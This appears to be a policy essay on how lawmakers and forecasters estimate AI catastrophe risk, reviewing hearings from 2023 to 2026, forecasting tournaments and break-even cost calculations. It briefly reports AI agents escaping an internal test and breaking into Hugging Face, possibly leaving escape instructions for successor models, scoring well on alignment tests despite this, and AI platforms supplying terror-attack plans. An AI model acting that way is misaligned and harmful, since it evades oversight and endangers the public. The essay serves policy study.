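A three-month Delphi study is useless when cases double every three days. Even a two-day delay matters, because cases grow by about 59% in that time. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modeling subgroup, estimated that reaching consensus took at most two extra days, which Hallett considers worthwhile.

Collecting separate estimates can be faster than agreeing on one. Staff could send experts three questions in the morning, collect private answers by evening, and publish the median, the range and the reasons the next day. Staff could skip seed questions at first, then use each week's forecasts to test the experts, since the outcomes arrive within days. They should keep the wording of the questions the same from week to week so that legislators can see whether the estimates are rising or falling. They should also date each table, because a two-week-old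 forecast may describe an outbreak that has since grown 25-fold.

Speed also makes it more important to separate decisions that can wait from those that can't. Alexander's plan in 1976 would have saved little money, because vaccine accounted for $100 million of the estimated cost, but it would have spared people the side effects. CDC staff raised the serious objection that the vaccine took two weeks to work, while the flu made people ill within days and could cross the country by plane. Neustadt and Fineberg still think the government should have decided separately on manufacture and mass vaccination.

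Waiting can be the irreversible choice, because a lockdown that starts a week early can end a week early, but nobody can undo a week of infections. Hallett summarizes Britain's response to COVID-19 as "too little, too late" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

Legislators can plan for both mistakes by writing the conditions for acting into the law. In April 1976, Congress could have paid for the vaccine at once and released the money for injections only if swine flu appeared in a second location, or if Cooper and other health officials published their odds and explained why waiting was too dangerous.

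## How legislatures have asked about AI risk

In 1976, Congress heard that a swine flu pandemic was "a good likelihood", but nobody gave a numerical probability. Senators who questioned AI experts in 2023 heard similar phrases, largely because they asked about fears and remedies. Lawmakers have since begun to ask for numbers, but they seldom define the event clearly enough for two witnesses to interpret it the same way.

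### Two Senate hearings in 2023

On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of chatbots. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, then asked "what your biggest nightmare is".

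Blumenthal made it easy for Altman to avoid naming his worst fear by suggesting a milder answer in the question, and Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said the industry could cause "significant harm to the world". Having a critic testify alongside him helped, as the models of opposed witnesses would predict. But "significant harm" could mean anything from a rigged election to extinction, and nobody gave a probability.

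Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI later said on its website that he had an indirect interest through an investment fund that had put a small amount into the company. A written form covering indirect holdings would probably have revealed this before the hearing.

On July 25, the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists known for warning about AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio said that he and many colleagues had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades.

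Amodei's prepared testimony contained a more precise forecast. He saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would supply all the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, but the forecast is still hard to score because he did not name a test that would settle it or say whether "substantial" meant 10% or 60%. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Amodei might count this as evidence that his forecast was right.

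In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. Congress did not enact the plan. Altman had called for licensing in May, and critics suspected licensing would mostly burden OpenAI's smaller rivals.

### p(doom) in a closed room

On December 6, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on doomsday risks from AI. The guests included Bengio and Russell, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, and the head of a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. Schumer opened by asking everyone for their p(doom). Some guests answered and others declined.

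Schumer put the same question to a varied group at the same time, which rarely happens in hearings. But he asked for their p(doom), a term with no agreed event or date. The guests also answered aloud, so each could adjust their answer to what others had already said.

The refusals could have distorted the result badly. Suppose 16 guests attend, and eight privately put the risk at 1% while the other eight put it at 20%, for an average of 10.5%. If six of the first group refuse to answer because they find the question silly, the average of the remaining answers rises to 16.2%. If instead six of the second group refuse because their employers would dislike the publicity, it falls to 4.8%. A senator in the room would not know which had happened. Asking guests to write their answers on slips of paper that defined one event and included a box for "I can't say, because…" would have taken a few minutes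 and lost less information.

Schumer's office published the guests' written statements but no transcript, so the public can't tell who gave which number or check anyone's answer later. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators issued a roadmap for AI policy. The roadmap gave no probability of catastrophe, but it asked Senate committees to work with experts on how likely artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) is and how large its risks would be.

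### The House of Lords puts dates on its words

In 2023, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords issued a call for evidence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It asked how, over the next three years, the models would develop and what the greatest opportunities and risks would be. The committee heard 41 witnesses, including staff of AI companies, academics and publishers, and reported in February 2024. It noted that witnesses could have an interest in exaggerating or downplaying the risks.

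The committee borrowed a table from the government's National Risk Register that grades disasters by deaths, injuries and cost. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers events that kill more than 1,000 people or do more than £10 billion in damage. Readers therefore knew roughly what the committee meant by a catastrophe, whereas few people who discuss p(doom) make clear what outcome they mean.

The likelihoods were less clear. The table compares the committee's wording with the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use.

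| Danger | Period | Committee's wording | Chance of the danger if the yardstick applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Three years | "not likely", though nobody can rule it out | No exact equivalent |
| Existential disaster | Three years | "almost certain" not to happen | Up to about 5% |
| Existential disaster | Ten years | "highly likely" not to happen | About 10 to 20% |

Taken literally, the last line implies an alarming level of risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, with no time limit. The committee surely meant something much smaller than 10%, because it told the government not to let existential risk distract it from more immediate problems. People often say "highly likely not" when they mean "I'd be amazed", but the phrase allows a much higher chance of disaster than they intend.

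The same risk register could have prevented this. It sorts likelihoods into five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. To pick a band, members would have had to decide whether the ten-year risk was closer to 0.1% or to 10%, and they might have found they disagreed.

The time limits were an improvement on the Senate's hearings. The three-year statements expire in February 2027, so a later committee can soon check the one about catastrophes and ask the same witnesses for new estimates. The Lords published the evidence with the report, and the government replied in writing.

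### "On a scale of one to 10"

On December 17, 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American academics whose reputations were tied to their views. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has written books arguing that nobody can control superintelligent AI. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school studies how people use AI at work, wrote a bestseller about it, and talks regularly to people at AI companies.

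The Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), records Lord Murray asking witnesses what effects they foresaw over the next ten years and "what degree of certainty you would attach to your forecast". The question was good because it set a period and asked for a probability, though it let the witnesses choose the event.

Yampolskiy cited prediction-market forecasts of human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He then described AI improving itself, trillions of dollars' worth of free labor, and unemployment "that we have never seen before". He said there was probably a 90% chance "of that happening within that timeframe".

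"That" could refer to human-level AI by 2030, mass unemployment by 2030, or the whole chain. He probably meant only the first, because he added that companies can take decades to adopt existing technology, as happened with video calls. But a member could understandably have concluded that the professor put a 90% chance on mass unemployment. Murray next asked how to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it remains unclear from the transcript what the 90% refers to.

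Mollick gave no probability. He expected AI to change work and education greatly even if it stopped improving. He couldn't dismiss the risk of massively destructive superintelligence, but said he had no way to measure it. He cited forecasts about a mathematics contest to show how badly experts had predicted AI's progress, and recommended planning for several scenarios. His refusal was useful because he explained which part of the question he didn't know enough to answer, and answered the rest.

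Sir Desmond Swayne then held up a book he had received in the mail, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With the right to life in mind, he asked how concerned the witnesses were about superintelligent AI, "say, on a scale of one to 10".

Yampolskiy said "eleven". Mollick first said "a four or a five", then "a five", and urged members not to let his answer discourage them from listening to people who say eleven.

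Swayne asked about concern, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and how easily the witness worries, so these answers can't be read as probabilities of 110% and 50%. A witness who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may rate her concern at ten, while another who puts it at 20% may say five because she sees no point in worrying. Mollick explained that he was skeptical that superintelligence would come, but chose a middling number because the whole world could be lost.

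Mollick's advice to listen to more worried colleagues showed members that two experts can disagree about the odds and still both want lawmakers to take the danger seriously. But nobody asked either witness what probability he had in mind when he gave his number, though asking would have taken no longer than what came next. After Yampolskiy's "Eleven", Swayne asked about stocking up and building a bunker, and after Mollick's "five", the chair moved on to another member's question.

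Parliament published the transcript, so anyone can read the exact wording of each question, which nobody can do for Schumer's forum. Parliament gave the witnesses 14 days to send corrections.

### Coxon's resignation and the response in Congress

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lawmakers now had an incident to ask about as well as forecasts. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 written questions and asked for answers by August 24. One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). A company has to answer that question yes or no, admit that it doesn't know, or refuse, so it can't rely on a vague "could". As the minority party, though, the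 Democrats couldn't make AI executives testify under oath without the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He gave up his equity, an interest that former employees often keep. He wrote in his post that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current Anthropic employees backed him up, one of whom added that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

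Both statements have a time limit, but because they use the word "could", someone who puts the chance at 1% might have written them, as might someone who puts it at 60%. Coxon's sentence was also about what other people believe. A committee could check that with an anonymous survey of the companies' staff much more easily than it could check whether the belief is true.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" for AI systems. Other members urged caution. The senior Democrat on one committee anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility.

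It is risky for members to distrust any witness who gives a high probability. A witness who believes 60% would then have a reason to say 20%, and members would hear a narrower range of opinion than exists. A better response to an extreme prediction is to ask for the reasons behind it and for a near-term forecast that would test them.

The same Democrat liked the idea of a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me". Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed one, and Lieu had pitched the idea privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members worried that it would intrude on existing committees. Unlike a single hearing, a select committee with its own staff could put the same defined questions to experts every six months.

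Members of Congress were preparing AI legislation before any committee had collected probability judgments from experts. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and set up a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Legislators don't always need an agreed probability to act, but if they had one, opponents of a bill would have to say whether they rejected the estimate or only the remedy.

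Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on September 16. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. His letter promised a discussion of "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity" (quoted in Curi 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

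The letter assumed much of what a skeptical senator would have wanted to ask about, and the list included nobody likely to argue that the dangers were small. A hearing with three AI executives would have had the opposite fault. Cotra was perhaps the most useful choice, because she had examined a real incident and could separate what the agents did from what people feared they might do next. A private meeting may encourage senators to ask basic questions, but it leaves the public no record of any probabilities the experts gave.

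On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a public hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that does the same, testified. He recounts in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he said AI companies were working to automate the whole process of AI research. His guess for whether they would succeed was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

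This forecast is among the easiest in these hearings to check, because it has a number and a date only two years away. The event still needs a clearer definition, since a company might say that AI does all its research while people approve each large experiment. A single forecast of 50% also can't test the forecaster, because it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Senators would have learned more by asking for his probabilities for the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030.

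### The New York City Council asks for a number

Five days later, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills and invited all 51 members, the first time it had done so since 2022. The two groups of witnesses had very different stakes.

The first group of witnesses had left the leading AI companies. Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. The other four witnesses came from the companies. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google worked on policy. Logan Graham runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, as Chen notes in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). The company witnesses testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are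 racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it.

Menin asked each company witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). This wording has at least two meanings, since she could have been asking how likely the worst case is or how much damage it would do. It also doesn't specify an event or a date.

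Cahill replied that he didn't have a precise framework for this in front of him, which Menin called "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Dwyer said "I don't know", then added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best". None of the four companies' witnesses gave a number, according to Stan's *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (2026).

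Dwyer's answer deserved a better reply than that. If a 1% risk is already intolerable, a company deciding whether to train a dangerous model doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%. But the council was deciding on bills, and a rule that cut the risk by a tenth would remove 0.1 percentage points if the risk were 1% and 2 points if it were 20%. Members might accept a much more burdensome rule for the larger reduction.

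The answer also did not address risks below 1%. A member could have asked what the highest probability of catastrophe is at which OpenAI would keep training a model, and who outside the company reviews the "extremely strong case". Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 20% can hardly be sure it is acceptable. If OpenAI will not train models without an extremely strong case, it should have little objection to a law that requires one.

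The companies' silence was partly reasonable because the question was so vague. Anthropic's was harder to justify, since its chief executive has publicly put his p(doom) at 10 to 25%. Members could have read this figure to Graham and asked which event it referred to, by when, and whether his team's tests supported it. It would have been harder for him to explain a disagreement with his chief executive than to say "I don't know."

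### What the former researchers' numbers meant

Coxon told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" and that this could end in extinction. Gioino reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026) that Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

Coxon described losing control as "more likely than not" but said only that extinction "could" happen. If he thinks loss of control is 60% likely and would lead to extinction half the time, his probability of extinction is 30%. If he thinks it would do so one time in ten, his probability of extinction is 6%. Anyone who thinks this former Anthropic researcher called extinction more likely than not is attaching his probability to the wrong claim, as many people did with James Hansen's 99%.

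Turner's figure may describe the same event as Coxon's or a narrower one, since people could lose control of AI systems without any system taking over. He also told the council that companies were building their own adversary "with reasonably high chance". If he meant the same one-in-three chance, a US intelligence analyst would have to call that outcome "unlikely".

So council members heard probabilities only from people who had quit AI companies and were worried enough to say so in public. Their estimates ranged from about a third to more than half, while the median researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. The surveyed researchers may have been wrong, but a member who took the former employees' estimates as typical of the field would have been badly mistaken, and the companies' refusal to answer made that mistake more likely.

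The former employees' factual claims were easier to use. Kokotajlo said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they follow human intentions, and that OpenAI took days to notice what they had done. OpenAI can confirm or deny both claims. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff don't check it very carefully. An auditor could measure both. Each of these claims should affect a careful person's estimate of the risk, and members could have asked every witness by how much.

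Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, according to his office's press release on the hearing (2026). This was a way to learn about their interests without a disclosure form. A company may fight a rule that is merely expensive, so its answer doesn't establish which guardrail lawmakers should aim for, although the question implies that it does. Still, four answers would show which rules the companies expect to change their behavior.

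The council left a video of the hearing, its subpoenas and the ten bills. Among other things, the bills would require third-party approval of AI systems and give whistleblowers a share of fines. The council could still get comparable probabilities by sending all seven witnesses the same written list of dated events, like the questions that replaced p(doom) earlier.

### Labels, reports and later hearings

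New York's state senate had used a more orderly format nine months earlier. At a hearing on January 15, 2026, about AI in high-risk uses, it grouped witnesses into six panels: labor, industry, companies that deploy AI, academics and service providers, advocates, and community representatives. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez 2026), the chair's account from that May, keeps the same headings, so a reader can see at once which side a claim came from. But this grouping seats companies and their critics on separate panels, so neither can correct the other on the spot.

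Late in 2026, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was preparing further hearings, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Government investigators had asked the four most-used AI platforms for plans for a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four complied. Senators can now ask companies for testable forecasts instead of asking about frightening scenarios. They can ask each company what share of such requests its model will answer six months from now, then have the investigators repeat the test and compare the results with the forecasts.

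### AI hearings beside nuclear, climate and pandemic practice

Comparing these hearings with the best expert panels in other fields is a little unfair, because agencies ran those panels over months or years. Congress's hearings on climate change and swine flu had many of the same faults as the ones on AI. A senator in 1988 couldn't tell what share of climate scientists agreed with Hansen, just as a council member in 2026 couldn't tell how many AI researchers agreed with Coxon.

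The larger difference is in what lawmakers could draw on outside the hearing room. Nuclear regulators paid for studies in which every expert answered the same written questions and explained the answers. Climate scientists had a standing panel with a common scale. Members of the Lords committee did part of this work themselves by fixing a period and defining a catastrophe. Schumer and Menin each asked for a number without doing either, and got refusals.

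AI hearings most resemble the 1976 swine flu hearings, but several AI experts are at least willing to state a probability in public.

| Case | Who answered | What they were asked | Form of the answers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearings, 2023 | Company heads and academics | Worst fears, and how to regulate | Words, a few with dates | Public hearings and written testimony |
| Schumer's forum, 2023 | Companies, an investor, academics, campaigners | p(doom) | Spoken answers and refusals | Written statements, no transcript |
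| House of Lords, 2023–24 | 41 witnesses from many sides | Risks over three years | Likelihood words with time limits | Published evidence and report |
| UK human rights committee, 2025 | Two academics | Certainty of forecasts, then concern from one to 10 | 90% for an unclear event; "Eleven" and "a five" | Public transcript |
| US Senate subcommittee, September 2026 | Former OpenAI forecaster and others; Altman declined | How to prevent attacks by AI agents | One forecast of 50% by the end of 2028 | Public hearing and written testimony |
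| New York City Council, October 2026 | Three former researchers, four company staff | To "quantify" the worst case (company staff only) | "More likely than not", "roughly one in three", and no number from companies | Video and ten bills |
| Nuclear: NUREG-1150, final in 1990 | Experts chosen for differing views | The same written issues for each expert | Probability distributions | Reasons that each expert had checked |
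| Climate: IPCC | Authors whom governments nominate | To rate their main findings | Words tied to ranges, plus confidence | Review comments and an account of the evidence |
| Pandemics: swine flu, 1976 | Health officials speaking for advisers | Whether to pay for mass vaccination | "A good likelihood"; private odds of 2 to 20% | Hearings, then a study two years later |
| Pandemics: COVID-19 in Britain | Scientists whom the organizers often knew | Scenarios and policy options | Consensus, with confidence only sometimes | Minutes that left out minority views |

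## How far a committee should rely on AI risk estimates

The New York City Council heard alarming probabilities from two former AI researchers but had no record of how well either had forecast before. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected predictions about AI from hundreds of other people, and anyone can now check some of them against what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

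The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. They could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton researchers, describe the spread of the participants' answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

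| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Near zero to 1% |

The choice of participants probably affected these figures. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been the experts who took such risks most seriously.

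The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved, including some about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result on each of four tests of AI's abilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
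| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and events given that chance should happen about one time in 43, so this miss alone doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so they were closer to one test than to four. Multiplying the ratios between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent.

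On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters in both groups still failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, committee staff should print the recent trend beside each forecast and ask the witness to explain any difference.

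### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, starting with more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, plus 60 superforecasters. The institute found that the panel expected much slower change than the heads of AI companies did. The median expert thought the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI could push overall unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years.

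One of the panel's forecasts has already undergone a hard test. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the panel's superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. On November 20, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians,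 had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The panelists' written reasons help explain the error. Many who gave low figures pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was a fair record of human mathematicians, but weak evidence of what a new kind of solver could do. Others cited the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Their low figures partly reflected this delay, so they may have misjudged the mathematics by less than it seems.

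The panel's spring 2026 forecasts also looked cautious within weeks. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's measure. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR had published a figure of 3.1 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

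Panelists have revised their views. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been the more skeptical group in 2022, also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

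A committee shouldn't assume that AI advances will always arrive sooner than experts expect. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but that did not happen. The panel's record is better read as evidence that its ranges for AI progress have been too narrow at the fast end.

### What progress forecasts say about catastrophe

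In the tournament, the people who forecast AI progress best did not agree about the risk of catastrophe. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because participants differed little in accuracy and only 38 questions had answers. It can't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging catastrophic risk, but it gives a committee no reason to favor either high or low estimates of that risk.

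Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by the answer soon. A simpler explanation is that these participants expected the danger to come in the distant future.

A forecaster's errors about AI progress can still distort their estimate of its risk. When the superforecasters were told to suppose that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. So if their only mistake was to expect such AI too late, correcting it would raise their median to about 1%, still a third of the AI specialists' median. Something else must explain the rest of the gap, such as different views on how hard powerful AI will be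 to control.

The Riemann proof shows how one result can support opposite conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against superintelligent AI, called it the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams replies that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model might solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. A committee member could ask each of them what AI would have to do next, and by when, if their view were right.

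### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to an AI takeover to base an estimate on. Narayanan and Kapoor say that past animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

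A good theory can help estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones should occur. There is no such theory for AI, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

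They argue that a track record can't validate that judgment, because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

That figure is so large because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so much of the difference in their scores comes from luck. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both almost equally and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every event has less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 are enough. People can therefore detect this kind of exaggeration in fields with plenty of rare events. But nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about AI disasters, so the argument still holds for extinction.

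Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment. They worry, less convincingly, that scoring rules push a forecaster torn between 0.01% and 1% toward the top of her range. If she finds both figures equally plausible, her probability is their average, about 0.5%, which is the right number for weighing costs.

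Their strongest point concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "some experts feel that the risk is 10%" is a poor explanation to give a company that has to stop releasing its models openly. Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who did use the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters tend to beat specialists. The questions answered since then don't support that advice, since the superforecasters were no more accurate than the specialists overall and did worse on those four tests of AI.

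### Who has to prove what

Stuart Russell, who has long warned about AI, is also skeptical of the percentages. During pre-trial testimony in Musk v. OpenAI on December 2, 2025, a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from, and that giving a percentage was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

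Russell's conclusion was the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thought people would accept a risk of extinction of about 1 in 100 million per year, and nothing he had heard from company heads or other experts suggested that the risk was close to that low. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is 5,000 times the risk he thought people would accept.

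Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Russell about the evidence but disagree with him about who bears the burden of proof. They want people who would restrict AI to justify their probabilities, while Russell wants developers to show that the risk is tiny. Better forecasts won't settle that disagreement, because it concerns how much risk companies may impose on everyone else. A committee should say openly which side it expects to prove its case.

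Lawmakers' votes depend on probabilities even when a report leaves them out. If the chance of disaster is the only unknown in a bill's costs and benefits, voting against the bill makes sense only if that chance is below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor hint at their own level when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies roughly 0.015%. They also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commented that nobody can be confident of those claims if nobody can estimate the risk.

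This reply has limits. Members may vote against a bill because they distrust the agency that would enforce it, so a vote doesn't reveal exactly what they believe. Needing a probability also doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate. But the reply does simplify the committee's task, because members don't have to know whether the risk is 4% or 20% if they only need to know whether it is high enough to justify a particular bill.

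### Finding the break-even probability

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth. If the chance is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or *p* × $1 trillion. It breaks even when:

*p* = $10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%

Pooling the estimates of the four imaginary experts in the section on Delphi gives 21%, 17% or 4.5%, depending on the pooling rule. The lowest individual estimate was 0.1%. The table shows what each of these figures implies, including for a weaker measure that cuts the chance by only a hundredth.

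| Probability of the loss | Net gain if the measure cuts it by a tenth | Net gain if it cuts it by a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | $200 billion | $11 billion |
| 17% | $160 billion | $7 billion |
| 4.5% | $35 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| 0.1% | −$9 billion | −$9.9 billion |

For the stronger measure, the committee doesn't have to choose a pooling rule, because all three rules give a probability above the 1% break-even point. Only the expert who estimated 0.1% would oppose it. For the weaker measure, the break-even point rises to 10%, and whether the measure is worth adopting depends on the rule. Members might therefore learn more by asking how well the measure works than by asking for another p(doom) estimate.

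Staff can also check whether a dispute over the experts' weights matters by varying the weight on the expert who answered 0.1% and splitting the rest equally among the other three. If they average the four answers, that expert's weight must reach about 97% to reverse the decision on the stronger measure. If they use the geometric mean of the odds, 55% is enough.

The costs and the risk have to cover the same period. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, the committee has to compare that with the risk in one year. A 21% risk spread evenly over 25 years is about 0.9% a year, just below the break-even point, so none of the four figures would justify the measure.

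### What the calculation leaves out

Some harms, such as deaths or the loss of democratic control, have no agreed dollar value, and the value members choose can decide whether a measure is justified. If they valued the loss at $10 quadrillion instead of $10 trillion, the break-even point would fall to 0.001%, and even the expert who put the risk at 0.1% would support the measure. If they treated the loss as infinite, any probability above zero would justify any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. A committee should state the value it assumed and show how a larger or smaller one would change the result.

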